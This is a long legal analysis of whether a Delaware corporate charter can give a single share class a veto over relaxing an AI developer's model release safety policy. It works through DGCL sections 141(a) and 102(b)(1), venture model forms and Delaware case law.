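# Can a Delaware charter give a share class a veto over operational decisions, such as relaxing an AI safety policy?

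## What investors' vetoes usually cover, and where a safety policy falls

A veto in a corporate charter lets the holders of one class of stock block something that the board of directors or the other stockholders want to do. Investors in private companies routinely obtain such vetoes. Most cover changes to the make-up of the corporation itself, such as a merger, an issue of new stock or a charter amendment, and leave the running of the business to the board. Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and its law gives the drafters of charters considerable freedom. Could a charter go further and require a stockholder's consent to an operational decision? For example, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) may have a written policy on the tests and safeguards that a new model needs before release. Could its charter forbid the company to relax that policy unless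 one particular stockholder agrees?

### Who decides what in a Delaware corporation

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, which lawyers usually call the charter, with the state under section 101 of the Delaware *General Corporation Law* (DGCL). The stockholders, who are the people and funds that hold the corporation's shares, elect a board of directors. Under DGCL section 141(a), the board manages the business or directs its management, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The board appoints the officers, such as the chief executive.

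By default, stockholders decide few matters. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, officers handle routine operations, while stockholders elect and remove directors and vote on charter and bylaw amendments, mergers and other fundamental transactions, and a few lesser matters, such as advisory votes on executive pay. A treatise chapter, *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, describes the same division, in which the board, among other tasks, "determines corporate policies".

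A charter can change this balance by dividing the stock into classes, or into series within a class, and giving each its own rights. A class can consist of a single share. Founders and employees typically hold common stock. Venture investors buy preferred stock, whose holders are paid first if the company is sold and often elect their own director.

The rules that bind a corporation are ranked, and the statute comes first. Section 121 of Delaware's corporation law subjects every corporation to that law's restrictions, whatever the charter provides. The charter ranks second. It is hard to change, since an amendment needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, and according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, it is the only standard venture financing document that the company files with a government agency. The bylaws rank third and, according to another firm, Nixon Peabody, largely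 govern internal procedure, such as board meetings and officers' roles. Contracts rank last, including any stockholder agreement, which is a contract between the corporation and some of its stockholders. An internal policy is not part of this ranking, and employees follow it because the board or the management has told them to.

### The standard lists

The usual reference point for investors' vetoes is a set of free forms from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of American venture investors. According to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page, the forms are meant to establish industry norms without favouring either the investor or the entrepreneur. The September 2023 text of the model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, lists acts that the corporation may not carry out without the consent of a negotiated percentage of the preferred stock.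 Lawyers call the items on this list protective provisions. The model investors' rights agreement, which is a contract, lists matters that need the approval of the director or directors whom the preferred stockholders elect (NVCA 2024, updated in April).

| Subject | Model charter: preferred stockholders consent | Model agreement: investors' director approves |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, sale of the company, dissolution | Yes | Not listed |
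| Charter and bylaws | Any amendment, or only harmful ones | Not listed |
| New stock | Yes, with an option to exempt junior stock | Not listed |
| Dividends and buybacks | Yes, with exceptions | Not listed |
| Size of the board | Optional | Not listed |
| Debt | Borrowing above a set sum | Borrowing outside the annual budget |
| Subsidiaries and other companies | Subsidiaries with outside owners | Loans to them, or stock in them |
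| Annual budget | Not listed | Material changes during the year |
| Executive officers | Not listed | Hiring, dismissal and pay |
| Technology | Only a sale or exclusive licence of nearly everything | Sale or licence of material technology outside ordinary business |
| Strategic partnerships | Not listed | Deals above a set sum, $1 million in the form |

The acts listed only in the charter are structural changes to the corporation or its securities, while those listed only in the agreement are operational decisions about how to run the business.

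The NVCA revised both forms in October 2025. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal* (2025) covers staged investment, national security rules and governance policies, but mentions no change to the charter's protective provisions. NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), however, no longer has the director-approval list in its old place among the company's covenants, so the right-hand column describes the 2024 form and the many signed agreements based on it.

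Charters have long backed the operational list in the investors' agreement, so the table does not show a strict split between charter and contract. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Modeling the Market* explains that in *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, read section 141(d) of the DGCL to mean that only a charter, not a bylaw or an agreement, can make a decision depend on a specific director's approval. The NVCA's drafters therefore put a matching term in the model charter. JD Supra's *Recent Revisions to NVCA Series A Model Legal Documents* describes an early form of it, in which Article Sixth bars the board from approving anything on the agreement's list without the approval of the investors' director. It is therefore ordinary for a charter to back a director's veto over budgets and executives, but unusual for it to give such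 a veto to a stockholder.

### Borderline cases

Borrowing is partly a structural matter, because lenders get paid before any stockholder, and partly an operational one, because companies borrow to meet payroll. The model charter lets the parties require the preferred stockholders' consent for debt above a dollar limit, which is a crude but workable way to separate the two. Alternatively, they can lift the restriction whenever the board approves with the investors' director in favour. Under either option, they can exempt equipment leases, bank credit lines and trade debts in the ordinary course of business.

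A veto over changes in the company's line of business proved harder to draft. Older versions of the agreement required the director's approval to "change the principal business" or to enter new lines of business. The NVCA's drafters replaced both phrases with a test of material changes to the approved budget because, according to their note, the old words were ambiguous and a budget test is easier to administer. If a software company starts selling hardware and the hardware shows up as an unbudgeted expense, nobody needs to decide whether the company has changed its principal business. A veto over safety policy could be as hard to draft, because "relax" could cause at least as much argument as "principal business" did, and there is no budget line to test instead.

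An optional entry in the model charter bars the corporation from creating, selling or distributing digital tokens, such as a cryptocurrency, unless the board approves with the investors' director in favour. This comes close to a product veto, because some companies' product is a token. But investors worry about tokens largely because selling them raises money outside the stock structure, so the entry is weaker evidence than it first appears that investors want product vetoes.

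### Why practice divides them this way

The most obvious reason is speed. A board meets regularly and its members already know the business, whereas getting stockholders' consent requires sending papers to funds that may have had no part in the discussion. The NVCA reminds drafters in its notes that board approval is in practice easier to obtain. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* reports that companies keep even the list of structural matters that need stockholders' consent short in their first financing rounds, to save administrative work and legal fees, and that the list grows as they raise more money.

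Another risk is hold-up, in which someone whose consent is necessary demands concessions in return for it. Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and all its stockholders, but stockholders may generally use their consent rights in their own economic interest, according to the notes to the NVCA model charter, which cite a 2012 Chancery decision, *In re Synthes*. An investor with a stockholder's veto over the hiring of executives could refuse every candidate until the company offered better terms in the next financing. Vetoes over hiring and budgets would create such opportunities every few months, far more often than a veto over mergers. The notes describe approval by the investors' director as a common compromise between a stockholder veto and plain board approval. Morrison Foerster's *Maintaining the Balance of Power in Venture-Backed Startups* (2024) reports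 that more aggressive investors still push for stockholder approval of some operational matters, often on the theory that a different standard of fiduciary duty then applies.

Publicity is another reason to keep vetoes out of the charter. Anyone can get a copy of a charter, and a company may not want competitors and future investors to see how much control it has given away. Morrison Foerster describes management teams that ask to move vetoes from the charter to a stockholder agreement for this reason. The firm was writing after a Chancery ruling, *Moelis*, cast doubt on such agreements. The law has changed since then, and Richards, Layton & Finger (2026) list a Delaware Supreme Court decision in the same case, dated January 20, 2026.

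Investors have their own reason to limit their vetoes, since they do not want a court or a regulator to treat them as running the company. Delaware courts impose fiduciary duties on a stockholder who controls a corporation, and an investor's many operational vetoes can help a plaintiff argue that it has control. Foreign investors face a further difficulty under the federal law that screens foreign investment. The NVCA's 2025 agreement has optional terms that withhold certain rights from foreign investors unless the board approves. These rights include involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about releasing a "critical technology". If an AI model fell into that category, a foreign investor with a veto over its release would need advice on whether consenting as a stockholder counts as voting shares.

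### Where a release policy falls

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies that tie the release of a model to tests and safeguards. A simple policy might bar the release of any model that gives real help with making a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The board adopts the policy, or management adopts it with the board's knowledge. Whoever adopted it can relax it the same way, by a board resolution or a decision of the responsible officers. Stockholders don't vote on adopting or relaxing the policy, because neither is among the few matters that the law reserves for them.

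The two lists are separated by whether a decision changes the company's structure, not by how important it is. Creating even a small new series of stock is structural, whereas closing the company's largest factory is operational. Relaxing a release policy is also operational because it leaves the stock, the charter and the ownership of the company as they were, though it may well matter far more, to the company and to everyone else, than issuing a few more shares.

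The NVCA forms deal with internal policies in two places, and both fit this classification. Under the governance covenant in the NVCA's 2025 agreement, the company submits a set of policies to its board, keeps them in effect unless the board decides otherwise, and needs the board's approval for any material amendment or waiver. The covenant also allows for an additional vote if a policy requires one, so the drafters foresaw that a policy might need more protection than board approval alone. An optional entry in the NVCA's 2024 list requires the investors' director to approve any investment that is inconsistent with the company's approved cash management policy. This is a veto tied to an internal policy, but it covers departures from the policy rather than changes to it, and it belongs to a director rather than a share class. The entry on licences of material technology might also cover some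 AI releases, for example if a company that had only ever sold access to its models offered one for download under a licence. A company that did this regularly could argue that such licences were part of its ordinary business.

### The sample clause

A drafter who wanted a stockholder to hold the veto might put the following into the developer's charter:

> The Corporation shall not, without the prior written consent of the holder of the one outstanding Class S share, change its release policy to allow the release of a model that the policy barred before the change.

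The clause restricts only changes that relax the policy. The board can still tighten the policy whenever it likes, and it can decline to release a model that the policy allows. The holder cannot order a release, write the policy or object to a release that the existing policy permits. If the policy is weak to begin with, the clause just stops the board from weakening it further. The clause may also fail to cover waivers. If the company exempts a single model without changing the policy's text, it has arguably changed nothing, and the holder would have to argue that the waiver counts as a change.

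The usual objections to operational vetoes apply unevenly to a veto over relaxing a safety policy. Delay is a smaller problem than it would be with budgets, because a company revises its safety policy less often than it hires and a single holder can sign a consent in a day. Even a day may be too long for a board whose rival has just released a stronger model, though. Hold-up is, if anything, a worse problem, because no other stockholder can supply the missing consent. Publicity, usually an objection, helps a developer that wants employees, customers and governments to believe in its policy, because anyone can look up the restriction.

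Custom among venture investors does not determine whether the clause is valid under Delaware law. The statute has to permit a charter to take part of such a decision away from the board, and there may be some core board authority that no charter can remove. If there is, the clause's validity also depends on whether that authority covers a release policy. The parties could try a contract with the same holder, but it might bind the board less firmly or create its own legal problems.

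The clause also raises a difficulty because it depends on a document outside the charter. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery distinguished between "facts ascertainable" outside a charter, on which its terms may depend, and a private agreement, which a charter may not incorporate by reference. A release policy that the company can rewrite does not clearly fall into either category. It is also unclear whether relaxing the policy without the holder's consent would be void from the start or would stand unless someone challenged it in time. Nor is it clear whether the holder may refuse consent for any reason, or what the directors owe the other stockholders if the holder refuses and the directors believe the old policy is ruining the business.

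## The statute's permission: sections 141(a) and 102(b)(1)

Three provisions of the DGCL bear on whether a charter may require a stockholder's consent to a business decision. Section 141(a) gives the board the power to manage the corporation unless the charter provides otherwise. Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit the directors' powers, and section 102(b)(4) allows it to require more votes than the statute does. None of the three distinguishes structural transactions from operational decisions.

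### The words and their history

The first sentence of section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, puts the "business and affairs" of every Delaware corporation under a board of directors, "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. A board has power over a release policy only because the policy is part of the corporation's business and affairs, and a charter may provide otherwise for any part of them.

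Under the second sentence of section 141(a), when a charter does provide otherwise, the people it names exercise the board's powers and perform its duties "to such extent" as the charter provides. The charter can name people who are not directors, and it can give them only some of the board's powers and duties. Section 102(b)(7) confirms that non-directors can hold these powers. It lets a charter shield directors from damages for some breaches of duty, and it extends the shield to anyone else who exercises board powers under a section 141(a) provision.

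Section 102(b)(1) permits a charter to include any provision "for the management of the business" and any provision "creating, defining, limiting and regulating" the powers of the corporation, its directors, its stockholders or a single class of stockholders. Both permissions apply only "if such provisions are not contrary to the laws of this State", and most of the hard cases depend on how courts apply that condition.

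Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does "for any corporate action", whether the vote is of the directors, all the stock, or one class or series. "Any corporate action" is very broad, but the word "larger" makes it unclear whether the section covers an operational veto. The DGCL requires no stockholder vote on a release policy. A drafter can argue that the sample clause requires a larger vote because any vote is larger than none. A sceptic would reply that the section only lets a charter raise a vote that the statute already requires, such as the vote on a merger. Section 102(b)(1) is a better basis for the veto because it does not raise this problem.

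Delaware's general corporation statute has let charters limit directors' powers since it was passed in 1899. Section 8 of the original act, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Providing a General Corporation Law*, allowed such limits in nearly the words of today's section 102(b)(1), with the same proviso. Section 20, however, put the business under a board of at least three directors and made no exception for charter provisions. The statute had that exception by 1967, when the legislature rewrote the whole statute in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1 of Title 8*. Section 141(a) was then a single sentence, and section 102(b)(4) already had its present wording.

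In 1969, the legislature added the sentence about who exercises the board's powers. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Delaware Code* (1974) then replaced "managed by a board of directors" with "managed by or under the direction of" a board, which better describes a company whose officers do most of the managing.

### Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe

Vice Chancellor Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery read sections 141(a) and 102(b)(1) together in *Jones Apparel Group, Inc., and MSC Acquisition Corp., v. Maxwell Shoe Company* (2004), a takeover dispute. He had to decide whether a charter could take away a power that the statute expressly gave the board.

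Jones Apparel publicly offered $20 a share for Maxwell Shoe in February 2004. Maxwell's board rejected the price, and Jones then tried to remove the directors. Jones had missed the deadline for the annual meeting, so it planned to collect written consents, which are signed forms that let stockholders act without a meeting. A record date determines which stockholders may sign, and the 60-day period for delivering consents starts when the first valid one reaches the company.

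Maxwell's board set March 25 as the record date, before anyone had delivered a consent. But Article VII of Maxwell's 1994 charter provided that the record date "shall be the first date on which a signed written consent" arrived at the company, and Jones delivered one on April 21. The board relied on DGCL section 213(b), under which directors "may fix a record date". If they don't, and the decision needs no prior board approval, such as removing directors, the section sets the record date as the day the first consent arrives, the same rule as in Article VII.

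Maxwell first argued that Article VII applied only when the board had not already chosen a date. Strine found no such exception in the article's text, so he had to decide whether the article was valid.

Maxwell's main argument relied on how the DGCL is drafted. It counted 48 provisions that expressly refer to variation by charter, often with the phrase "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation". Section 213(b) has no such phrase, so Maxwell argued that a charter could not limit the board's power to set the date. Strine replied that this reading would make section 102(b)(1) redundant, because the phrase would always be what authorised the limit. He suggested that a more sensible purpose of the phrase is to make clear that a charter can change the rule but a bylaw cannot.

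Strine also relied on *Stroud v. Grace* (1990), in which the Court of Chancery had upheld a charter term that required a 75% stockholder vote before the company issued stock. Section 161, which gives directors the power to issue stock, contains no special phrase either. He added that if Maxwell were right, ordinary charter limits on buying back stock or lending money to officers would also be in doubt.

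Maxwell then tried to narrow section 141(a). On its reading, a charter could move a board power to another person, who would take on fiduciary duties along with it, but could not simply abolish the power. Strine saw no basis for this in the text. The words "to such extent" suggested to him that a charter may withdraw some authority from the board without giving it to anyone else. He also cited *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), in which the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a limit on directors' authority partly because the limit was not in the charter. (The same requirement lay behind the *Moelis* litigation over a stockholder agreement, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided on grounds of delay, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain.)

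Maxwell's concessions hurt its case most. It accepted that a charter could let the "stupid nephew" of the company's founder set the record date, provided the nephew assumed fiduciary duties. Because of *Stroud*, it also accepted that a charter could make any exercise of board power depend on a stockholder vote of 75% or more. Strine saw little logic in letting a charter impair a board's power so severely but forbidding it to replace that power with a fixed rule. He held Article VII valid and set the record date at April 21.

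### How far the reasoning reaches

Strine described sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) as provisions "of broad effect" that apply to a great many exercises of corporate power. He quoted Ernest Folk, a law professor whose proposals had helped shape the 1967 statute, for the view that Delaware corporations have "the broadest grant of power in the English-speaking world" to organise themselves internally. Nothing in this part of the opinion is limited to record dates.

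Other parts of the court's reasoning are specific to record dates. Article VII only made one of the statute's own default rules mandatory. Even without it, a stockholder could have set the record date before Maxwell's board did by delivering a consent for a single share. Section 228 also lets a charter abolish action by written consent altogether, so it was odd to treat setting the record date for those consents as a power a charter could not take from the board. A release policy has no statutory default, and no other section lets a charter deal with the subject.

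Strine also left open whether a charter could strip a board of its power to approve a merger or a charter amendment. He said these questions involved "far more serious intrusions on core director duties" than Article VII. FindLaw's *Jones Apparel* (2008), an article for practitioners, argues that the ruling gives very little guidance on which limits are allowed. According to the article, lawyers had typically advised clients to limit a statutory power only where the relevant section expressly allowed for a limit, but after the ruling they had to wonder whether a charter could, for example, remove the board's discretion over dividends.

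The sample clause is in some ways an easier case than Article VII. It puts a condition on a board decision but leaves the board to make it, whereas Article VII took the decision away from the board. Maxwell conceded that a charter may impose such a condition, at least where the condition is a stockholder vote, and *Stroud* had upheld an example. The clause also doesn't conflict with a specific grant of power like the one in section 213(b), because no section of the DGCL mentions safety policies or product releases. The board's authority over these matters comes from section 141(a), and the same sentence of that section contains the charter exception, which is the special phrase required under Maxwell's losing theory.

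A judge inclined to protect "core director duties" could put the release of a model nearer to a merger than to a record date, because when to release it, and after what tests, may be the most consequential business judgement that an AI developer's directors make. A record date is procedural, and a board can run a company without choosing it. But *Stroud* involved the power to issue stock, which is also significant, and ordinary venture charters require the preferred stockholders' consent to mergers. The question Strine left open was about depriving the board of its say, which the sample clause does not do.

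### Whether the label matters

Lawyers could describe the Class S holder's veto as a limit on the board's power, a transfer of some of that power to the holder, or an extra voting requirement. "Limit" fits best, because a holder who can only block a change has not taken over the board's job. But "transfer" is partly accurate, because once the board has voted to relax the policy, the holder alone decides whether the change takes effect.

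Whether a charter term relies on section 102(b)(1) or section 141(a) makes little difference to its validity. Section 102(b)(1) covers limits on directors and powers for a class of stockholders, while section 141(a) covers transfers of board power. Strine saw no reason to permit delegations of board power but forbid limits on it. A drafter also cannot use section 141(a) to avoid the proviso in section 102(b)(1) against provisions "contrary to the laws of this State". Section 141(a) has no such proviso, but Strine read the two sections together and concluded that mandatory Delaware law overrides a charter term under both.

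Whether the veto is labeled a transfer of board power, a limit on it or a voting requirement may matter more once the clause is in operation. Section 141(a) attaches the board's duties to its powers, so a stockholder who sues over a refusal will want to call the veto a transfer and argue that the holder took on a director's obligations, while a holder who wants to be free to refuse will call it a limit. Calling it a voting requirement brings in section 102(b)(4) and the argument over "larger". When Maxwell suggested that *Stroud* should have rested on that provision and on section 151(a), which governs the terms of shares, Strine called the reading "questionable" and kept to section 102(b)(1).

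### New York's conditions

New York starts from the opposite assumption. Section 620(b) of its Business Corporation Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Agreements as to voting*, covers charter terms "otherwise prohibited by law" because they improperly restrict the board or give its management powers to shareholders or their nominees. The section permits such terms if the corporation meets several conditions. According to one opinion in the New York case *Triggs v. Triggs*, the legislature meant to overrule, at least in part, older decisions that had struck down shareholders' agreements. The permission is still narrow, because New York's general rule that the board manages the corporation, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 701*, makes an exception only for charter terms authorised by section 620(b) or by a provision on officers.

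Delaware imposes comparable conditions only on companies that choose to be close corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Close Corporations; Special Provisions*, a close corporation must have no more than 30 stockholders of record, restrict transfers of its shares and make no public offering. Section 351 allows its charter to have the stockholders manage the company instead of a board.

| | New York, section 620 | Delaware close corporation, section 351 | Any Delaware corporation, sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) |
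|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed to add the term later | All shareholders, voting or not | All stockholders, voting or not | The usual vote on a charter amendment |
| Later shareholders | Must have notice or consent in writing | Notice on share certificates | No condition |
| Public trading | Term lapses if shares are listed or regularly quoted | No public offering | No condition |
| Directors' liability | Moves to the shareholders who agreed, as far as the term controls the board | Falls on the stockholders | Duties pass with any powers the charter transfers |

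The Delaware legislature knew how to write such conditions, but it attached none to sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a). An ordinary Delaware corporation can therefore adopt the sample clause over a minority's objections, and the clause binds the stockholders who voted against it. The clause also stays in force if the corporation lists its shares on a stock market. This matters to an AI developer that expects to go public, because in New York a veto that depended on section 620(b) would lapse on the first day of trading, perhaps when pressure for faster releases was greatest.

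Delaware gives charter drafters more freedom than New York does, but it gives stockholders less protection and leaves the limits on that freedom less certain. New York uses fixed tests that a lawyer can verify quickly: whether every shareholder agreed, whether later buyers had notice, and whether the shares trade publicly. In Delaware, the main check on validity is the proviso in section 102(b)(1), which judges apply case by case.

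How a provision is classified also matters more in New York. Section 709 of the same law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 709*, separately lets a charter raise the share of directors' votes needed for any specified item of business. A New York company could reserve one board seat for a director chosen by an investor and require a unanimous board vote to relax its release policy. Its lawyers would call this a voting rule under section 709, while an opponent would call it a restriction on the board that must satisfy section 620(b).

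### The case for a narrower reading

The best argument against reading Delaware's general sections so broadly comes from the close-corporation rules. Section 350 protects written agreements by which a close corporation's majority stockholders restrict the board's discretion, and section 351 lets the stockholders manage the business themselves. Both impose directors' liabilities on the stockholders who take control. The legislature would have had little reason to enact these rules if every corporation could already do much the same through an ordinary charter, with no limit on the number of stockholders and no automatic liability. On the narrower reading, section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's work to other managers who owe the same duties, and section 102(b)(1) lets it adjust procedures. Neither would let a charter subject the board's business judgement to a stockholder who owes no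 such duties.

In *Zion v. Kurtz*, Judge Meyer (1980) held for the New York Court of Appeals that a stockholder agreement giving one share class a broad veto over a Delaware corporation's business was enforceable between the original parties, even though they had not completed all the formal steps the statute required. The corporation had two stockholders, Zion with the class A stock and Kurtz with the class B. Their agreement barred the corporation from "any business or activities of any kind" without class A's consent, apart from owning one named company and a few related matters. The corporation had breached the agreement by entering into two contracts without Zion's consent. The dissent objected that the veto shifted the management of every aspect of the business to a minority shareholder with no fiduciary obligations. It called the agreement an attempt to "sterilize" the board, contrary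 to the law of both New York and Delaware.

*Zion* is useful because the veto belonged to a share class and covered operations. It is weak authority for the sample clause because a New York court decided the case and the veto was in a contract that both stockholders had signed.

Most of the argument for the narrower reading fails on the text of the DGCL. Under section 341, the close-corporation rules apply only to a company that has chosen that form. Section 356 adds that they do not repeal any rule that applies to other corporations, so it would be strange to use them to narrow section 141(a) for those corporations. The dates also count against the narrower reading. The 1967 revision enacted the close-corporation rules alongside a section 141(a) that already had its charter exception. Two years later the legislature added the sentence allowing "such person or persons" as the charter names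 to exercise the board's powers, and it did not limit that sentence to close corporations.

The special close-corporation rules also have uses of their own. Section 350 protects agreements outside the charter, which section 141(a) does not mention. Section 351 dispenses with the election of directors, and section 355 lets a charter give a single stockholder the right to dissolve the company at will. Some overlap remains, and FindLaw observes that *Jones Apparel* makes the close-corporation form less useful. But overlap is common in a statute amended for more than a century, and it is a poor reason to ignore the word "limiting" in section 102(b)(1).

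The dissent's point about fiduciary duties is stronger, because a director owes those duties when blocking a decision and a stockholder may not. Still, the statute lets a charter give powers to "any class of the stockholders" without requiring that the class owe fiduciary duties. The dissent was also objecting to a veto over almost everything the corporation might do. The Class S holder can block only one kind of change to one policy, and the board keeps control of every other business decision. The dissent's objection would apply much more strongly to a charter that required the holder's consent to all of the developer's business.

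### The sample clause under the text

The clause begins "The Corporation shall not", and section 102(b)(1) expressly allows limits on the corporation's powers. This wording binds officers as well as directors, which is useful if management relaxes the policy without a board vote, but it does not make the clause any safer from challenge. Maxwell suggested that charters have more freedom to restrict the corporation than to restrict its board. Strine rejected the idea because, by default, the board exercises the corporation's powers. Section 102(b)(4) would help less if management made the change, because its permission concerns "corporate action". A board resolution to change the policy surely counts as corporate action, but an officer's memo might not.

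Section 102(d) gives some support to the charter's reference to an outside policy. It allows a charter term to depend on outside facts, including the corporation's own actions, such as a change in the release policy, but the charter must set out "clearly and explicitly" how those facts affect the term. To decide whether a change triggers the veto, someone has to compare what the old policy barred with what the new one allows, and the charter contains neither policy. A more careful drafter would identify the policy by title and date and state who makes the comparison.

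Nothing in the text excludes a veto because it covers operational decisions. Section 102(b)(1) lists "the management of the business" first among the subjects a charter may regulate, and a rule about which AI models a developer may release fits those words at least as well as a veto over mergers does. An opponent has to find some other rule of Delaware law that the veto breaks.

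## Where the permission ends

Section 102(b)(1) bars charter terms that are "contrary to the laws of this State", so an opponent of the sample clause has to name a law that it breaks. How hard that is depends on what counts as a law. If only statutes count, the opponent has little to cite. If all of the common law (the rules judges have made case by case) counts too, a charter could change hardly anything.

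### The Sterling test

The Delaware Supreme Court took a middle position in a 1952 merger case. Hilton Hotels owned nearly five-sixths of the Mayflower Hotel Corporation, whose only business was one hotel in Washington, and planned to absorb it. Minority stockholders sued, mainly over the price, but they also argued that Mayflower's board had never validly approved the merger because too few qualified directors had attended the meeting. The bylaws required a quorum of five. Six of the nine directors attended, but the plaintiffs argued that ties to Hilton disqualified four of them.

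Mayflower's charter allowed directors with such ties to count towards the quorum. The plaintiffs replied that the common law did not allow this, so the charter term was contrary to the laws of the state.

Chief Justice Southerland rejected the plaintiffs' reading in *Sterling v. Mayflower Hotel Corp.* (1952) because it would prevent stockholders from agreeing to modify any common-law rule about running a company, which would undo much of what the section grants. He concluded that a charter may depart from the common law unless the term violates a statute or a public policy settled in the common law or implicit in the DGCL. He declined to define public policy, calling its limits "ill-defined and changing". The Court of Chancery had relied on public policy in *Greene v. E. H. Rollins & Sons* (1938) to strike down a charter term that let a company force common stockholders to sell it their shares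 on demand.

The court upheld the quorum term because it only let the board meet and vote, and courts could still examine whether the merger was fair to the minority. The lower court had also given a practical reason: banning such terms would encourage companies to elect dummy directors. Callison's law review note on the case, in *Corporations*, cautiously describes the holding as covering "at least" those board decisions that stockholders must also approve.

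*Sterling* concerned a charter term that conflicted with the common law. In *Jones Apparel*, Strine adapted its approach to terms that conflict with a statute. Under his approach, a judge first applies the ordinary rules of statutory interpretation. If those do not settle the matter, the judge weighs the policies behind the statute and the common law, and strikes down the charter term only if it violates a mandatory rule. Much of the DGCL consists of default rules, so a charter term can differ from the statute without violating it.

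### Elections, removal and inspection

The clearest mandatory rules protect stockholders' power over directors. In *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network, Inc.*, Strine (2000) had to decide whether a charter could guarantee directors their seats. An investor, Gilat Communications, bought about 30% of Reliance, and the company's new charter named all seven directors, including the three founders. It gave no procedure for electing or removing them.

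The company was then a Texas corporation, and it moved to Delaware in August 1999. Meador and Gilat's directors later accused the Rohes of paying personal expenses with company credit cards, among other things, and in May 2000 Meador and Gilat used their votes to remove both women from the board. The Rohes sued, arguing that the charter entitled them to their seats at least until January 2002, when Gilat's commitment to stay invested ended.

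Texas law allowed a charter to fix directors' names and terms if all the shareholders approved. Strine ruled against the Rohes, holding that a Delaware charter can name directors only for an initial period. Section 211 requires an annual election, and section 141(k) lets a majority of the shares remove directors, a right Strine called "a fundamental element of stockholder authority". The DGCL makes an exception for classified boards, whose members serve staggered terms of up to three years, but a charter cannot go beyond that exception.

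Strine treated the company's vetoes differently. Most extraordinary transactions needed the approval of both Gilat and a majority of the directors whom Gilat had not appointed, so at least one of the Rohes had to agree. Before the removal vote, he ordered the board to give the Rohes notice of any action that would have needed one of their votes.

The Court of Chancery protected the same power in two other cases. In *Loew's Theatres v. Commercial Credit* (1968), it struck down a charter term that let only holders of 25% of the stock inspect the company's books. Strine later explained that stockholders need this right to monitor their directors. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (Reder, 2016) discusses *In re VAALCO Energy*, in which the court refused to let a company without a classified board restrict the removal of directors to cases of misconduct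 or other cause. The ruling had implications for about 175 other public companies, so a term can be invalid even if it is widely used.

The sample clause does not limit any of these rights. Stockholders who dislike the release policy can inspect the company's records and replace every director. An opponent could argue that the new directors would face the same veto, and that an election matters less if the winners cannot change the policy they campaigned against. But an investor's veto over mergers also binds newly elected directors, and if this argument were enough to invalidate a veto, most venture-backed companies would have unlawful charters.

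### Salzberg and the breadth of the permission

Blue Apron, Roku and Stitch Fix went public in 2017 with charters that required investors to bring claims under the Securities Act of 1933 in federal court. The Act, a federal law, lets investors sue over misleading statements in a public offering and allows them to choose a state court. Matthew Sciabacucchi, who had bought shares in all three companies, persuaded the Court of Chancery that the charter terms were invalid because the claims did not arise from Delaware corporate law.

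On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020). The court held that a charter term about securities lawsuits concerns "the management of the business", partly because it can save a company from defending the same case in two courts. Of 65 such filings in 2019, 22 had parallel actions in state and federal courts, and no procedure existed for combining them. The court restated *Sterling* and read the proviso as barring only results "forbidden by settled rules of public policy".

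The Court of Chancery had confined charters to a corporation's internal affairs, roughly the relations among the company, its directors and its stockholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Corporate Contract and the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2021) explains that the Supreme Court treated the internal affairs category as only a rule for choosing which state's law applies. A charter can therefore also cover matters in what the justices called an "Outer Band" beyond internal affairs. This helps answer the objection that the sample clause has no place in a charter because product safety concerns the public. The clause is probably an internal affair anyway, since it governs who inside the company must agree to a decision.

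*Salzberg* also makes an early challenge difficult. Sciabacucchi attacked the terms on their face, before anyone had applied them to a particular lawsuit, so he had to show that they "cannot operate lawfully or equitably under any circumstances". An opponent who sued on the day the company filed the sample clause would face the same burden. The suit would fail if the clause had a single plausible lawful use, such as refusing to let the company drop its biological-weapons test merely to launch a week before a rival. A stockholder who waited to challenge a particular refusal would have to prove much less.

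### Does permission for small companies imply a ban for others?

Sciabacucchi also relied on section 115, which the legislature added in 2015 to allow charters to require that internal corporate claims go to Delaware courts. He argued that by permitting one kind of forum term, the legislature had implicitly forbidden the rest. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument because section 102(b)(1) was clear, the two sections could operate together, and the 2015 legislation contained explicit prohibitions where the legislature wanted them.

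The close-corporation rules in sections 350 to 354 let some small companies restrict or bypass the board. The savings language in section 356 preserves the rules for other corporations, which counts against a sceptic's inference that those corporations are not allowed to do the same. *Salzberg* gives a further reason to reject this inference, which has the same form as the previous argument.

A sceptic could cite *Rohe*, where Strine inferred a prohibition from a permission. He reasoned that because the DGCL allows classified boards, it does not allow longer terms on other boards. But section 211 requires annual elections, and the classified board is an exception, so the requirement still applies to other boards. Section 141(a), by contrast, has its own exception for charter terms, which would remain if the legislature repealed the close-corporation rules.

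Section 354 is more awkward for a drafter because it protects close corporations from the objection that their arrangements treat the company like a partnership, run by its owners. Ordinary corporations have no such protection, so the objection might have some force against a very broad veto, such as the one in *Zion v. Kurtz*, which required a minority stockholder's consent for almost any business. The New York majority saw nothing in Delaware's public policy against such a term, even if it took all management away from the directors. That reading helps the sample clause but does not bind a Delaware court.

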